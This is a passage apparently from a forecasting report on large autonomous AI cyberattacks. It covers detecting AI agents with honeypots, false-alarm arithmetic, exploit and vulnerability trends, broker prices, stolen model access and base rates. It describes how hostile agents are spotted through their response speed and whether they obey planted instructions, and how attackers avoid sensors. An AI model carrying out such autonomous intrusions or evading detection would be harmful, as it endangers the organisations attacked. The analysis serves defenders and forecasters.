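| Writing style | 15 models told apart | Unclear, but simple orders to conceal it were not enough |

No single trait is enough to identify an AI agent. Speed helps distinguish agents from people but not from scripts, since Reworr and Volkov found that most ordinary bots also responded in under 1.7 seconds. A change of plan rules out a simple script, but the visitor could still be a person. Agents can also work at a pace a person could match. A web honeypot described on daily.dev recorded an apparent agent that sent 58 requests in 19 minutes, or about one every 20 seconds.

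Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, expect the recognisable traces of agents to be harder to establish than those of conventional attacks and to go out of date sooner. Models and harnesses change every few months, and hostile agents can use the same legitimate tools as a company's own agents. The traits most worth watching are therefore those that an attacker can't give up without hampering the operation. An attacker who targets only ten organisations a day may escape notice for a while, but would need nine months to reach 2,700.

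### Why most flags would be false

Even a very good detector can produce mostly false alarms when hostile agents are rare. If 100 of one million sessions are hostile agents, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of other sessions would flag about 90 hostile agents and 10,000 other sessions.

| | Hostile agents | Other sessions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
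| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only one flag in 112 is correct. If an analyst needs five minutes to check each flag, finding the 90 hostile agents takes about 840 hours, or 21 working weeks. For half of the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one session in 11,000.

The example favors the detector because it assumes 100 hostile agents per million sessions, far more than Palisade found. At one per million, the detector would still produce about 10,000 false flags and, on average, less than one correct flag.

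A second test helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. With the same error rates, it would keep 81 of the 90 hostile agents and only about 100 of the 9,999 false flags, so 45% of the remaining flags would be correct. This is why Palisade checked both whether visitors followed instructions and how quickly they responded.

Legitimate agents undermine that solution. An assistant that compares prices or books a trip for a customer may also follow written instructions and respond within seconds, so both tests can flag it. Suppose 50,000 of the million sessions come from such assistants and the detector flags 90% of them, because it detects AI rather than hostile intent. False flags would rise from about 10,000 to about 54,500, and only one flag in 607 would be correct, although the number of hostile agents hasn't changed.

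AI-driven traffic is growing quickly. Akamai (2026) reports that AI bot traffic on its network rose by more than 300% after it began tracking it, though crawlers that collect training data made up the largest share. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* reports that AI-driven traffic on the platform of the security firm HUMAN Security tripled in a year. Both companies see only their own customers' traffic. Even so, a detector that worked well in 2024 and hasn't been changed since is probably less reliable now.

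Website owners can filter out some of the harmless traffic because AI companies publish the addresses of their crawlers. A visitor that uses a crawler's name but comes from an unlisted address is an impostor. These lists can't cover assistants that run on customers' own computers. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose that agents carry credentials that others can verify, starting with agents that deal with critical infrastructure. Hostile agents wouldn't carry honest credentials, but as more legitimate agents carried them, an agent without them would stand out more.

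This is less of a problem for honeypots, because no customer has a reason to log in to a decoy server. A honeypot is therefore a better place to look for hostile agents than a busy shopping site, even though it sees far fewer sessions.

### Counting targets instead of agents

A monitoring body can look for many organisations under attack by the same method at the same time, without having to identify every agent. Such a pattern would be worrying whether or not AI was responsible. The body could count new sources, targets hit at once, or sectors affected, and the PaperCut campaign shows how much these measures can diverge.

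Counting new source addresses would not have revealed the campaign, because GreyNoise lists only two addresses that carried it out. By contrast, The Hacker News reports that the agent that attacked Perplexity used roughly 290 intermediary addresses against one company. New addresses are also normal. GreyNoise (2026) found that more than half of the attempts to run code on edge devices came from addresses it had never seen before.

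The number of targets hit at once would have worked much better. The agents got into 78 organisations in the first hour of the full campaign on 1 September, and into more than 223 servers by the end of that day. An alarm set at 50 organisations in a day would have gone off within the first hour, when more than four fifths of the eventual victims were still untouched. The campaign's total of 395 organisations also exceeds the warning level of 270 proposed for published cases, and no other published case clearly does. A person directed the agents but could not have approved each step at that speed, so the attack counts as supervised. It was also a near miss, because the attacker gained full control of the network at only 12 organisations and GreyNoise reports no stoppages.

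Spread across sectors is a less useful warning sign because it depends heavily on who buys the software. Schools and universities accounted for 204 of the 440 servers, probably because many of them use PaperCut. But the spread is a strong reason to pool data. Financial firms had six of the servers, healthcare and social care eight, and government nine, so a body that collects reports from only one of these sectors would have seen what looked like a minor incident. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend a worldwide exchange for this reason, and because attackers can divide their work among several AI companies' models.

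A workable indicator would be the largest number of organisations that one operation breaks into within 24 hours. The data would come from sensor networks and victims' reports, pooled across sectors. Scans alone shouldn't count, because researchers and search services scan the whole internet every day. The alert threshold of 50 organisations is a guess. Checking it against several years of past break-ins would show how often criminals using ordinary scripts exceed it, and therefore how many false alarms to expect.

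Deciding which break-ins belong to one operation is harder. Shared addresses, tools and writing style help, but unrelated attackers often use the same popular software. Sensors may also detect less of the preparation in future. The PaperCut attacker took target lists from a commercial service that catalogues internet-facing machines, and an attacker with such a list can skip the broad scanning that decoys pick up.

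One earlier sign came in early July, about eight weeks before the first PaperCut break-in, when GreyNoise began tracking the main address because of attacks on products from five other makers. GreyNoise doesn't report how many other addresses behaved the same way but never led to anything, so the value of that sign is unclear. A more certain warning, the first break-in at a real organisation, came only about 14 hours before the full campaign started.

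## Watching exploits and their prices

A sensor detects an exploit only when someone uses it. Counts of new flaws and working exploits could show earlier that attackers are better supplied, and the prices buyers offer could show how scarce exploits are. AI has already changed the counts a great deal, but its effect on prices is much harder to find.

### Flaws that attackers use

Otto reports that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. If zero-days turned up independently at a steady rate of 11 per month, a month with 22 or more would occur about once in 440 months. The increase is therefore unlikely to be chance, although the calculation overstates how unlikely because one attacker may use several zero-days together.

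A zero-day enters the count only when somebody discovers an attack that uses it. Clop probably had its MOVEit exploit for almost two years before anyone else knew about it. Better detection may therefore account for some of the 22 zero-days counted in August, and the count comes too late to warn of the attacks it includes.

Flaws that vendors had already disclosed account for slightly more than half of the recent growth in exploited vulnerabilities. Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Markovic, 2026, *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*). Subtracting the zero-days from each count and dividing by the number of months gives a rough monthly rate for the already disclosed flaws.

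| Exploited flaws per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.6 | 17.6 | 1.7 times |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 | 1.4 times |
| Already disclosed | 2.6 | 6.6 | About 2.5 times |
| Rated high-risk by Google | 2.3 | 9.4 | 4 times |

Google's researchers suggest that attackers may find it easier to have AI study a vendor's fix and write an exploit from it than to look for new flaws. The exploit_agent system wrote exploits this way.

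The high-risk count is the most relevant to a large incident. A Google analyst cited in Greig (2026) explained that such flaws have a direct impact without any major obstacle, and that attackers can usually exploit them reliably and on a wide scale. A possible alarm level is 20 such flaws in one month, about twice the 2026 average, though that number is a guess. Using it would require Google to publish the count monthly and keep its rating rules fixed.

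### A steady share of a growing total

The number of recorded vulnerabilities, exploited or not, has grown even faster. The security firm VulnCheck counted 100,222 for 2026 by 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. VulnCheck finds that attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, a share that has barely changed.

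The share of flaws that are exploited has held steady, but the number has doubled because the total has doubled. In 2025, 1.4% of 48,150 flaws would have been about 670. In 2026, 1.4% of 97,664 is about 1,370, close to the 1,363 that VulnCheck lists. The 2026 figure covers only ten and a half months, so the monthly rate has risen about 2.3 times. A company that needs a day to deal with each exploited flaw in its own software has twice as much work.

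Dividing one list by the other is risky, though. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, does not do this because more organisations can now issue the official identifiers, which increases the number of recorded flaws without affecting the number of attacks. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reports that some of these organisations have also been clearing backlogs. According to jericho.blog's *What do 2025 CVE numbers mean* (2026), the Linux kernel team knowingly gives identifiers to some bugs that aren't vulnerabilities, since any bug might turn out to be one.

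The share also depends on who counts the attacks. Google saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in the first eight months of 2026, about a sixth of VulnCheck's share. Google's figure was also steady, since 127 of 48,150 is 0.26%. Anyone who used Google's figure for one year and VulnCheck's for the next would see a false sixfold rise.

A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the growth in recorded flaws to people searching with AI. The flaws they find are more serious than average. Half of those that Google thinks AI discovered let an attacker run code on the target remotely, compared with 26% of the others. This difference may be due more to where researchers choose to use AI than to AI itself. Poireault (2026) reports in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that attackers have so far exploited only about 1% of AI-discovered flaws. That is slightly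 below VulnCheck's average for all flaws, so AI-found flaws don't yet seem especially attractive to attackers.

Forecasters have struggled to predict even the total number of published vulnerabilities. According to Trend Micro's *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026), a mid-year forecast by FIRST, an association of incident response teams, put the 2026 total at around 66,000. In September, the US cybersecurity agency CISA reported more than 67,000, and experts expected 96,000 by the end of the year. CVE.ICU's count passed 96,000 with almost seven weeks of the year left. Attacks are harder to predict than the publication of vulnerabilities, so a forecast of attacks needs an even wider range.

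### Time to exploit

Time to exploit is the interval between a flaw's publication and the first known attack that uses it, which is roughly how long defenders have to install a fix. VulnCheck's median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, but other measures give completely different results.

*The vulnerability that gets you is eight months old* (Heaton, 2026) uses 1,732 flaws from CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) covers 332 exploited flaws from late 2024 to mid-2026, using reports from real servers. The figure in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) is based on Rapid7's data.

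| Source | Median | Exploited within a week |
|---|---|---|
| Heaton | 242 days | 25% |
| VulnCheck, first half of 2026 | 80 days | Not given |
| CrowdSec | 2 to 7 days | 63% |
| Pogorelec | A week or less | 71% |

Much of the difference probably arises because Heaton measures the time until CISA confirms the exploitation, which can be long after the first attack, while CrowdSec measures the time until its servers detect an attempt. CISA's catalogue also omits some exploited flaws. In November 2026 VulnCheck set up decoys running OpenEMR, a medical records system, and attackers began to exploit five new flaws within 24 hours after these received identification numbers. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, counted over 1,000 attacks in 23 days, yet none of the flaws was in CISA's catalogue.

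The choice of flaws also affects how fast attacks appear to be. A network with detection rules for new, prominent flaws will record many fast attacks, while a catalogue that includes flaws from ten years ago will contain many slow ones.

The median can also fall without attackers getting faster, if the number of new flaws rises. Suppose attackers exploit 100 flaws each year ten days after publication and another 100 after 400 days. The median is 205 days. If the number of new flaws doubles, the next year's attacks will include 200 fast ones but still only 100 slow ones, because the slow ones use flaws published before the increase. The median drops to ten days. The number of recorded flaws doubled in 2026, so this effect could explain part of the fall in VulnCheck's median from 120 days to 80.

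To make quarters comparable, a monitoring body could follow each quarter's new flaws for the same length of time. It could report how many were exploited within seven days and within 30 days of their publication. These figures can't show whether attacks after 30 days have become rarer.

For planning, the fast attacks matter more than the median. According to CrowdSec, attackers used 36% of the exploited flaws within a day. An AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and one group of attackers was using it within four days of its disclosure. Five more groups were using it by the seventh day. Slammer's victims, by contrast, had 185 days to install a fix. Scoring systems that estimate how likely each flaw is to be exploited can help defenders decide which fixes to install first, but few organisations can install any fix within a day.

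### Hundreds of exploits that don't work

On 21 October 2026, developers fixed two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. Within days, hundreds of supposed exploits for the flaws were online. Otto reports that most didn't work and that AI had probably written them.

If nobody had checked which exploits worked, PHP alone would have exceeded an alarm level of 20 a week many times over. The episode shows how easily people can now produce something that looks like an exploit, but it is poor evidence of how many websites were in danger.

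*Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) covers the same problem over a longer period. By mid-August 2026, VulnCheck's reviewers had examined more than 17,800 published exploits and write-ups, equal to 87% of the total for all of 2025. The monthly rate was about 39% higher than in 2025. But the share of exploits on the code-sharing site GitHub that they accepted as real fell from around 51% to 45%. If the same decline applied to every source, the number of real exploits per month would have grown by about 23%. The most common reason for rejecting an entry was that it contained no exploit code.

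Testing a sample of exploits takes less work than testing all of them. Suppose 400 exploits appear for one flaw, and a laboratory tests 40 at random and finds two that work. The best estimate is 20 working exploits in total, but anything from two to 68 is plausible. This uncertainty hardly matters for an alarm, because attackers need only one reliable exploit, which they can copy. It is more useful to record the date when someone first confirms a reliable exploit for widely used software. For weeks, BlueKeep's public exploit would not have counted as reliable, because it kept crashing its targets.

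### The backlog of unfixed flaws

AI can find flaws much faster than people can fix them, so the number of known, unfixed flaws is another candidate indicator. The best-documented backlog comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026 to find flaws in important software with its Mythos model. Anthropic reports some of these flaws to open-source projects and keeps a public ledger. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products.

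VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compared two versions of Anthropic's figures.

| | 8 September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Total findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Entries made public | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,670 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |

The 37,966 findings are candidates that a model produced, so comparing them with the 217 fixes is misleading. External reviewers had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). The same rate may not hold for the rest. Anthropic also runs a scanner that sends findings to maintainers without human review. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, had rejected 19 of the scanner's 34 published reports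 and confirmed six, all of low severity.

A fairer comparison uses confirmed flaws. Reviewers confirmed 1,433 more between late August and 2 November, while the ledger gained 15 fixes between VulnCheck's two checks, or about one fix for every 96 newly confirmed flaws. Even this exaggerates the gap, because fixes appear in the ledger late. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that by the end of November, Anthropic put the number patched at 629 out of 5,087. The early November ledger also listed 5,087 flaws as disclosed to maintainers, so the two figures for fixes probably differ more because of how fixes were counted than because of a month of rapid repairs. Depending on which figure is right, between 88% and 96% of the disclosed flaws were still unfixed.

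An unfixed flaw does no harm while only its finder and the maintainers know about it, so the danger depends on how soon somebody else finds it. Anthropic is seeing more of these rediscoveries as models improve. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the company's wait before publishing a serious flaw from 90 days to 30, starting with reports made on or after 1 January 2027. Some serious flaws are already past the 90-day deadline, and Anthropic plans to publish those reports after giving the maintainers another 30 days.

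Forecasters can therefore test the indicator by recording now how many of these overdue flaws they expect attackers to exploit within 30 days of publication, then checking the result. If attackers exploit almost none of them in that time, the size of the backlog is a poor indicator of the risk of attack.

A better measure than the total would be the number of confirmed serious flaws that have gone unfixed for more than 30 days in software used by at least 2,700 organisations. Developers and disclosure coordinators could report this number without naming the software. A doubling within a quarter might trigger an alarm, though nobody has the past data needed to check that threshold.

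### Who buys exploits

An exploit broker buys zero-day exploits from their developers and resells them, mainly to governments that want to spy on phones and computers. The broker tests the exploit and usually demands exclusive rights. It often pays in instalments that stop if the vendor fixes the flaw, which gives sellers a reason to stay silent. The trade leaves few public records except the lists of maximum prices that some brokers publish to attract sellers.

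Zerodium, founded in 2015, made price lists for exploits well known. Crowdfense, based in the United Arab Emirates, and the Russian firm Operation Zero later advertised much larger sums.

| Date | Buyer | Target | Highest advertised price |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | Zerodium | iPhone | $1 million |
| September 2016 | Zerodium | iPhone | $1.5 million |
| January 2019 | Zerodium | iPhone | $2 million |
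| September 2019 | Zerodium | Android phone | $2.5 million |
| September 2023 | Operation Zero | iPhone or Android phone | $20 million |
| April 2024 | Crowdfense | iPhone | $7 million |

These prices don't form a single series because the buyers and the exact requirements differ, such as whether the phone's owner has to click on something. Operation Zero raised its offer a hundredfold, from $200,000 to $20 million. The increase probably reflected richer customers, a wish for publicity, or both, since phones had not become a hundred times harder to hack.

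Actual payments can be far lower. A former manager at an American defence contractor pleaded guilty in October 2025 to selling exploit components to a Russian broker. According to the US Department of Justice, he sold at least eight and made about $1.3 million. That is roughly $160,000 each, though a component is worth less than a complete exploit.

Phone exploits are also a poor guide to the risk of a large incident, because one is more likely to start in servers, office computers or the devices at the edge of a company's network. In its 2019 price list, Zerodium offered up to $1 million for a Windows exploit that needed no click, the kind a worm would use. Some exploits cost attackers nothing, such as those leaked before WannaCry.

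### How long a zero-day lasts

The price a buyer will pay for an exploit depends on how long it will keep working. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studied more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. The exploits and the flaws they used lasted 6.9 years on average before public disclosure. A quarter lasted less than about 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Once someone had found a flaw, writing the exploit took a median of 22 days.

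Ablon and Bogart also estimated how often two parties find the same flaw. Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a typical stockpile within a year, and less than 1% within 90 days. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, got a much higher rate of 15% to 20% a year from public records of bugs in browsers and other software. For Android, the rate reached 20% within 90 days. Two parties are naturally more likely to find the same bug when many people are looking for it and vendors pay rewards for it than when it is in a secret collection.

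The two rates give very different estimates for the Glasswing backlog. If 4,870 disclosed flaws are unfixed, RAND's rate implies that other people would find fewer than 50 of them within 90 days, while the Android rate implies about 970. Most of these people would be defenders, but the higher figure would give attackers far more chances. Both studies predate AI that can search for flaws by itself, so the true rate could now be higher than either. Anthropic says that rediscovery is increasing but gives no rate, and publishing one would be among the most useful things it could do for forecasters.

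### What a change in price would mean

If AI makes exploits easier to produce, their prices should fall. But prices also fall when buyers lose interest, for instance because they have started using AI to make their own exploits. A rise in prices could mean that vendors have made their products harder to attack or that buyers have more money. The number of exploits sold helps distinguish between these explanations.

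| | More exploits sold | Fewer exploits sold |
|---|---|---|
| Price falls | More supply, perhaps from AI | Less demand |
| Price rises | More or richer buyers | Harder targets |

In September 2019, Zerodium cut its top price for one type of iPhone exploit from $1.5 million to $1 million. Its founder said that iPhone exploits were flooding the market, and in May 2020 the company temporarily stopped buying several kinds because it had received too many. Since the price fell while the number of exploits on offer rose, the cause was probably greater supply. Someone who saw only the price might have concluded that governments wanted fewer iPhone exploits.

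Faster rediscovery could also lower prices and raise sales without any increase in supply. Suppose a government would pay $100,000 for each year that an exploit works. If the exploit lasts 6.9 years, the average RAND found, it is worth up to $690,000. If AI helps vendors find and fix the flaw within a year, its value drops to $100,000, and the government has to buy a replacement every year. The price has fallen and the number of sales has risen, but the buyer still has only one working exploit at a time. Tracking prices therefore requires an estimate of how long exploits last as well as the number sold.

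No public price series shows an effect of AI yet. Advertised prices change too rarely and cover too few products to reveal one, and brokers don't publish what they pay or how many exploits they buy. A government that buys exploits could build a better series from its own records by tracking prices for the same few products every quarter. Until one does, price changes are at most a reason to investigate, and an alarm shouldn't depend on them.

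### Stolen access to AI models

Attackers can buy anonymous access to closed models through middlemen. Google Threat Intelligence Group also describes tools that pool many accounts behind a single connection so that several users can share the cost. Stolen access keys add to the supply. In March 2026, criminals compromised LiteLLM, a program that connects other software to several AI models, in an attack that could have exposed many organisations' keys.

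Google gives no prices for this market, and there is little public evidence of them. The cloud security firm Sysdig reported in early 2025 that one service was selling a month of access for about $30. One price from one seller can't show a trend. A fall in price could mean that thieves had stolen more accounts, that AI companies had become worse at closing them, or that attackers had switched to models they can download.

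Buyers of stolen access are mostly paying for anonymity and for a better model than they could download for free. Saving on computing is unlikely to be their main reason, since a full attempt at The Last Ones cost less than $100 even at advertised rates. The gap between the price of stolen access and the cost of running a downloadable model would therefore be more informative than either alone. If the gap shrank while AI companies were closing stolen accounts as quickly as before, attackers would probably have decided that downloadable models were good enough.

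## Turning the signs into a probability

Test scores, attack counts and exploit prices come in different units, but a forecaster can combine them by estimating how much each should change the probability of a large autonomous incident. This requires a precise forecasting question and a starting estimate of how often such incidents happen.

### Writing a question that events can settle

A usable forecasting question specifies the event, the threshold, the date and the source that will settle the answer. Under the definitions adopted earlier, the question could be "Will a large autonomous incident begin between 1 January and 31 December 2027?" The full text would include the thresholds for loss and disruption, the test for autonomy, the deciding bodies and the twelve-month deadline.

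A good public model is the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025). It lists the countries and kinds of infrastructure that count, and sets minimum levels of harm, such as a two-hour outage or losses above $1 million. Its AI requirement is weak, because a credible report calling the attack "AI-assisted" would have been enough to meet it. It also excludes disruption caused only by defensive measures. If the attack on the British benefits system had fallen within the question's period, forecasters could have disputed whether it counted, because the department took its own services offline.

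Small differences in a forecasting question's wording can decide its answer. In a survey that closed on 10 June 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked when the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days later the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count, because Anthropic had already released them.

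The source chosen to settle a forecasting question can also disappear. *Findings From the White Hat Cyber Forecasting Tournament* (Brooks, Rosenzweig and Beck, 2023) describes 43 cybersecurity questions, six of which had no clear answer. Several failed because a company had stopped publishing the statistic meant to settle them. A question should therefore name a second source, and a person or panel to decide if both sources fail.

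Automated trackers are a poor way to decide whether an incident has occurred. OECD's *Agentic AI Drives Surge in Global Cybercrime, Identity Theft, and Ransomware* (2026) classifies an article about a general trend as an "AI Incident", with an explanation written by AI. A threshold for "losses caused by AI" would also be hard to apply, since GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* concludes that AI's contribution will remain uncertain even after the fact. It is easier to ask how large the total loss from an attack was and, separately, whether AI ran it.

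### A base rate for something that hasn't happened

Even if no event has happened yet, we can still put an upper limit on its monthly chance. If that chance is p, the chance of n months in a row without an event is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 40 months without an event, the 95% upper bound is 3/40, or about 7.5% a month, because if the true chance were higher, an event would very probably have happened by now.

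That isn't very reassuring, because 7.5% a month is 61% a year. The rule also assumes the chance was the same every month, but AI models improved so fast during this period that AISI had to shorten its estimate of their doubling time within three months. A month without an incident in 2023 is therefore weak evidence about 2027, and the result depends heavily on which months you treat as comparable.

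| Start of the count | Quiet months to November 2026 | Upper bound per month | Laplace's estimate per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023, when the catalogue of AI hacking incidents begins | 47 | 6% | 2% |
| January 2025, the first year with recorded autonomous attacks | 23 | 12% | 4% |
| May 2026, the first full month after Mythos Preview | 7 | 35% | 11% |

The upper bounds use the exact formula, because the rule of three is too rough for short records. The last column uses Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary month with an event and one without, giving a single estimate of 1/(n + 2) after n months without an event. With only seven months of data, the imaginary months have a large effect, and 11% a month is probably too high. The latest months count as quiet only provisionally, because investigators may still find that a recent attack passed the threshold.

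Another approach starts from large incidents of any kind. NotPetya and the attack on Jaguar Land Rover pass the threshold, and WannaCry probably does. Three incidents in the ten years from 2017 to 2026 is a rate of 2.5% a month, though a full list could be longer. If one large incident in five is autonomous from now on, which is a guess, the base rate is 0.5% a month. That is 6% over a year, while Laplace's 2% a month is 22%. A reasonable starting range for 2027 is therefore 6% to 22%.

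*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) argues that a shortage of trained attackers, not of vulnerable targets, limited the number of past attacks. AI agents could remove that limit, which is a reason to raise the probability. But defenders have lowered the rate of attacks before. According to *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), individual hackers regularly released large worms from 1998 to 2005, until better security made this much harder.

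### Why average losses mislead

Cyber losses are heavy-tailed, so a few extreme events can cost more than all the others combined. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion, and that worst-case versions of these attacks could have cost around $100 billion. WannaCry's accidental kill switch halted it after seven hours.

Suppose that each tenfold increase in the loss makes an event five times rarer. These probabilities are invented.

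| Loss from one event | Chance in a year | Contribution to the average annual loss |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 20% | $200 million |
| $10 billion | 4% | $400 million |
| $100 billion | 0.8% | $800 million |

The rarest event accounts for more than half of the average loss, yet there is an 85% chance that it won't happen in 20 years. An average calculated from a typical 20-year record would therefore be far too low. A single question about losses above £1 billion also doesn't separate this event from smaller ones, so forecasters should also ask about losses above £10 billion and £100 billion.

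### Updating on a sign

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a sign should change the forecast. It is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. A sign that precedes 80% of events and appears in 20% of quiet periods has a ratio of 0.8/0.2, or 4.

The ratio multiplies the odds, not the probability. A 2% chance is odds of 2 to 98, and multiplying by 4 gives 8 to 98, or about 7.5%. Counting months gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 months, 20 have an event, and the sign precedes 16 of those events. The sign also appears in 196 of the 980 months without an event. An event therefore follows 16 of the 212 signs, or about 7.5%.

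The absence of a sign is also evidence. This sign is missing before 20% of events and in 80% of quiet months, a ratio of 0.25, so its absence in a given month lowers the chance of an event from 2% to about 0.5%.

Suppose a second sign with the same rates appears. If it is independent of the first, both in the months before events and in quiet months, the odds rise to 32 to 98, a probability of about 25%. If it only repeats the information in the first, the probability stays at about 7.5%. Real signs usually fall somewhere in between, and treating them as independent is probably the easiest way to produce an alarmingly high forecast by mistake.

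### Signs that move together

Many of the signs covered so far have a common cause. A more capable model raises test scores, helps attackers write exploits faster, and leads to more reported autonomous attacks and more agents on honeypots, so one model release could trigger all four signs in the same month.

Signs that concern a single software flaw are also related. Publishing an exploit leads to scanning, then to crashes and small attacks. BlueKeep had nearly all of these signs but no large worm followed, so counting each as separate evidence would have made the false alarm worse. Warnings from several governments may likewise rest on the same intelligence.

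The number of organisations exposed through one supplier is probably more independent of the other signs, since it depends mostly on who buys and updates the software. Incidents inside AI companies are partly independent of criminal activity because they depend on how the companies run their tests, although better models affect both.

A cautious forecaster can group the signs by cause, keep only the strongest sign in each group, and multiply the likelihood ratios of those signs. A sign that is nearly always present, such as rising test scores, has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Such a trend can still justify a higher base rate, but using it again as a monthly update would count it twice.

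None of the indicators proposed so far has a measured false-alarm rate for large autonomous incidents, so any likelihood ratio assigned to them is a judgement. Repeating the calculation with a ratio half as large shows whether the decision would change.

### CAUSE and the attempt to forecast attacks

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, began research on forecasting ordinary cyberattacks in 2016 under a programme called CAUSE. Federal News Network's *Forecasting cyber attacks not a rainy day goal for Intel community* quotes IARPA's director on the signals the agency hoped to use, including attackers' chatter, their web searches and black-market prices for zero-days. Software had to issue the warnings without a person filtering them.

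IARPA's *Cyber-attack Automated Unconventional Sensor Environment (CAUSE) Proposers' Day* (2015) set ambitious targets. The hit rate had to rise from 50% in the first phase to 80% in the last. Over the same period, the share of false warnings had to fall from under 50% to under 10%, and the average lead time had to rise from two days to five.

*DARKMENTION* (Almukaynizi, Marin and colleagues, 2018) reports results for one system built under the programme. The system searched more than 400 hacker forums and markets for mentions of known flaws, and learned which mentions tended to come a few days before attacks on a particular company. These were everyday attacks, such as malicious emails and malware on office computers. The table shows the combined monthly results for a defence company from July to September 2017. The comparison system issued random warnings, based on how often attacks had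 happened before.

| | DARKMENTION | Random warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings issued | 174 | 73 |
| Attacks matched, out of 113 | 41 | 21 |
| Hit rate | 36% | 19% |
| Share of warnings that were right | 24% | 29% |

DARKMENTION matched about twice as many attacks as random warnings did, but its warnings were right slightly less often. Almukaynizi and colleagues report a clear improvement on a score that combines both measures, though much of that improvement seems to come from issuing more warnings. The test was strict because a warning had to name the right type of attack on the right day. Even so, these totals are well short of the first-phase targets.

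Robert Rahmer, who managed CAUSE, told Daly (2019) that the social media signals showed promise but were each weak on their own. He also said that subjective judgements by security staff had made it hard to establish which attacks had happened. IARPA planned to report its final analysis in March 2019, but no overall result seems to be public.

### EPSS, which forecasts flaws

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) has an easier task. Every day it estimates the probability that attackers will exploit each published flaw in the next 30 days. According to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), its inputs include the vendor, the flaw's age, online mentions and public exploit code. The model also has plenty of events to learn from. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* reports evidence of around 12,000 exploited flaws every month.

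Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* found that fixing every flaw with an EPSS version 3 score of at least 0.1 would cover 80% of the exploited flaws, and that half of the flaws fixed would be ones attackers used. Version 5, the current one, came out in June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* gives it 0.633, compared with 0.514 for version 4, on a scale where a perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0.025. Empirical Security helps build EPSS, so an outside test is more useful.

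Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) ran such a test on EPSS version 4 in *Ties at the Top*. They took 38,368 flaws published in 2025 and selected the top 5% by EPSS and, separately, the top 5% by the standard severity score, using each flaw's scores 30 days after publication. Over the following 180 days, CISA added 40 of the flaws to its catalogue of exploited flaws. The EPSS group included 16 of those 40, and the severity group included five. For early 2026, the EPSS group included three of 11 and the severity group four, too few to say which score was better.

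In the 2025 result, the hit rate was 40% and the false-alarm rate about 5%, so the likelihood ratio was about 8, twice that of the invented sign above. Yet only 16 of the 1,919 selected flaws, or 0.8%, later entered the catalogue, because the base rate was 0.1%. A prediction that any one selected flaw would enter the catalogue would nearly always be wrong, but the selection would still help a company decide what to fix first, because the selected flaws were about eight times as likely to enter it as the average flaw.

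Martinuz and Ceravolo counted only flaws that CISA listed more than 30 days after publication, which excluded 92 that were listed sooner. CISA's catalogue is also much narrower than the data on attempted attacks used to train EPSS. Both differences probably help explain why their result is so much lower than Cyentia's 80%.

### What forecasters have said so far

Forecasters have mostly given low probabilities to AI cyberattacks within a year or two, and the forecasts that have come due leaned toward the correct outcome. In *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023), Metaculus asked its forecasting community whether such an attack would use large language models "in some important way" before 2025. According to Manifold's copy of the question, *Will a major cyberattack/malware use LLMs in some important way*, $10 million of damage would have been enough to qualify.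 Metaculus' *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (2023) required that the disaster be "widely attributed" to an AI cyberattack before 2025.

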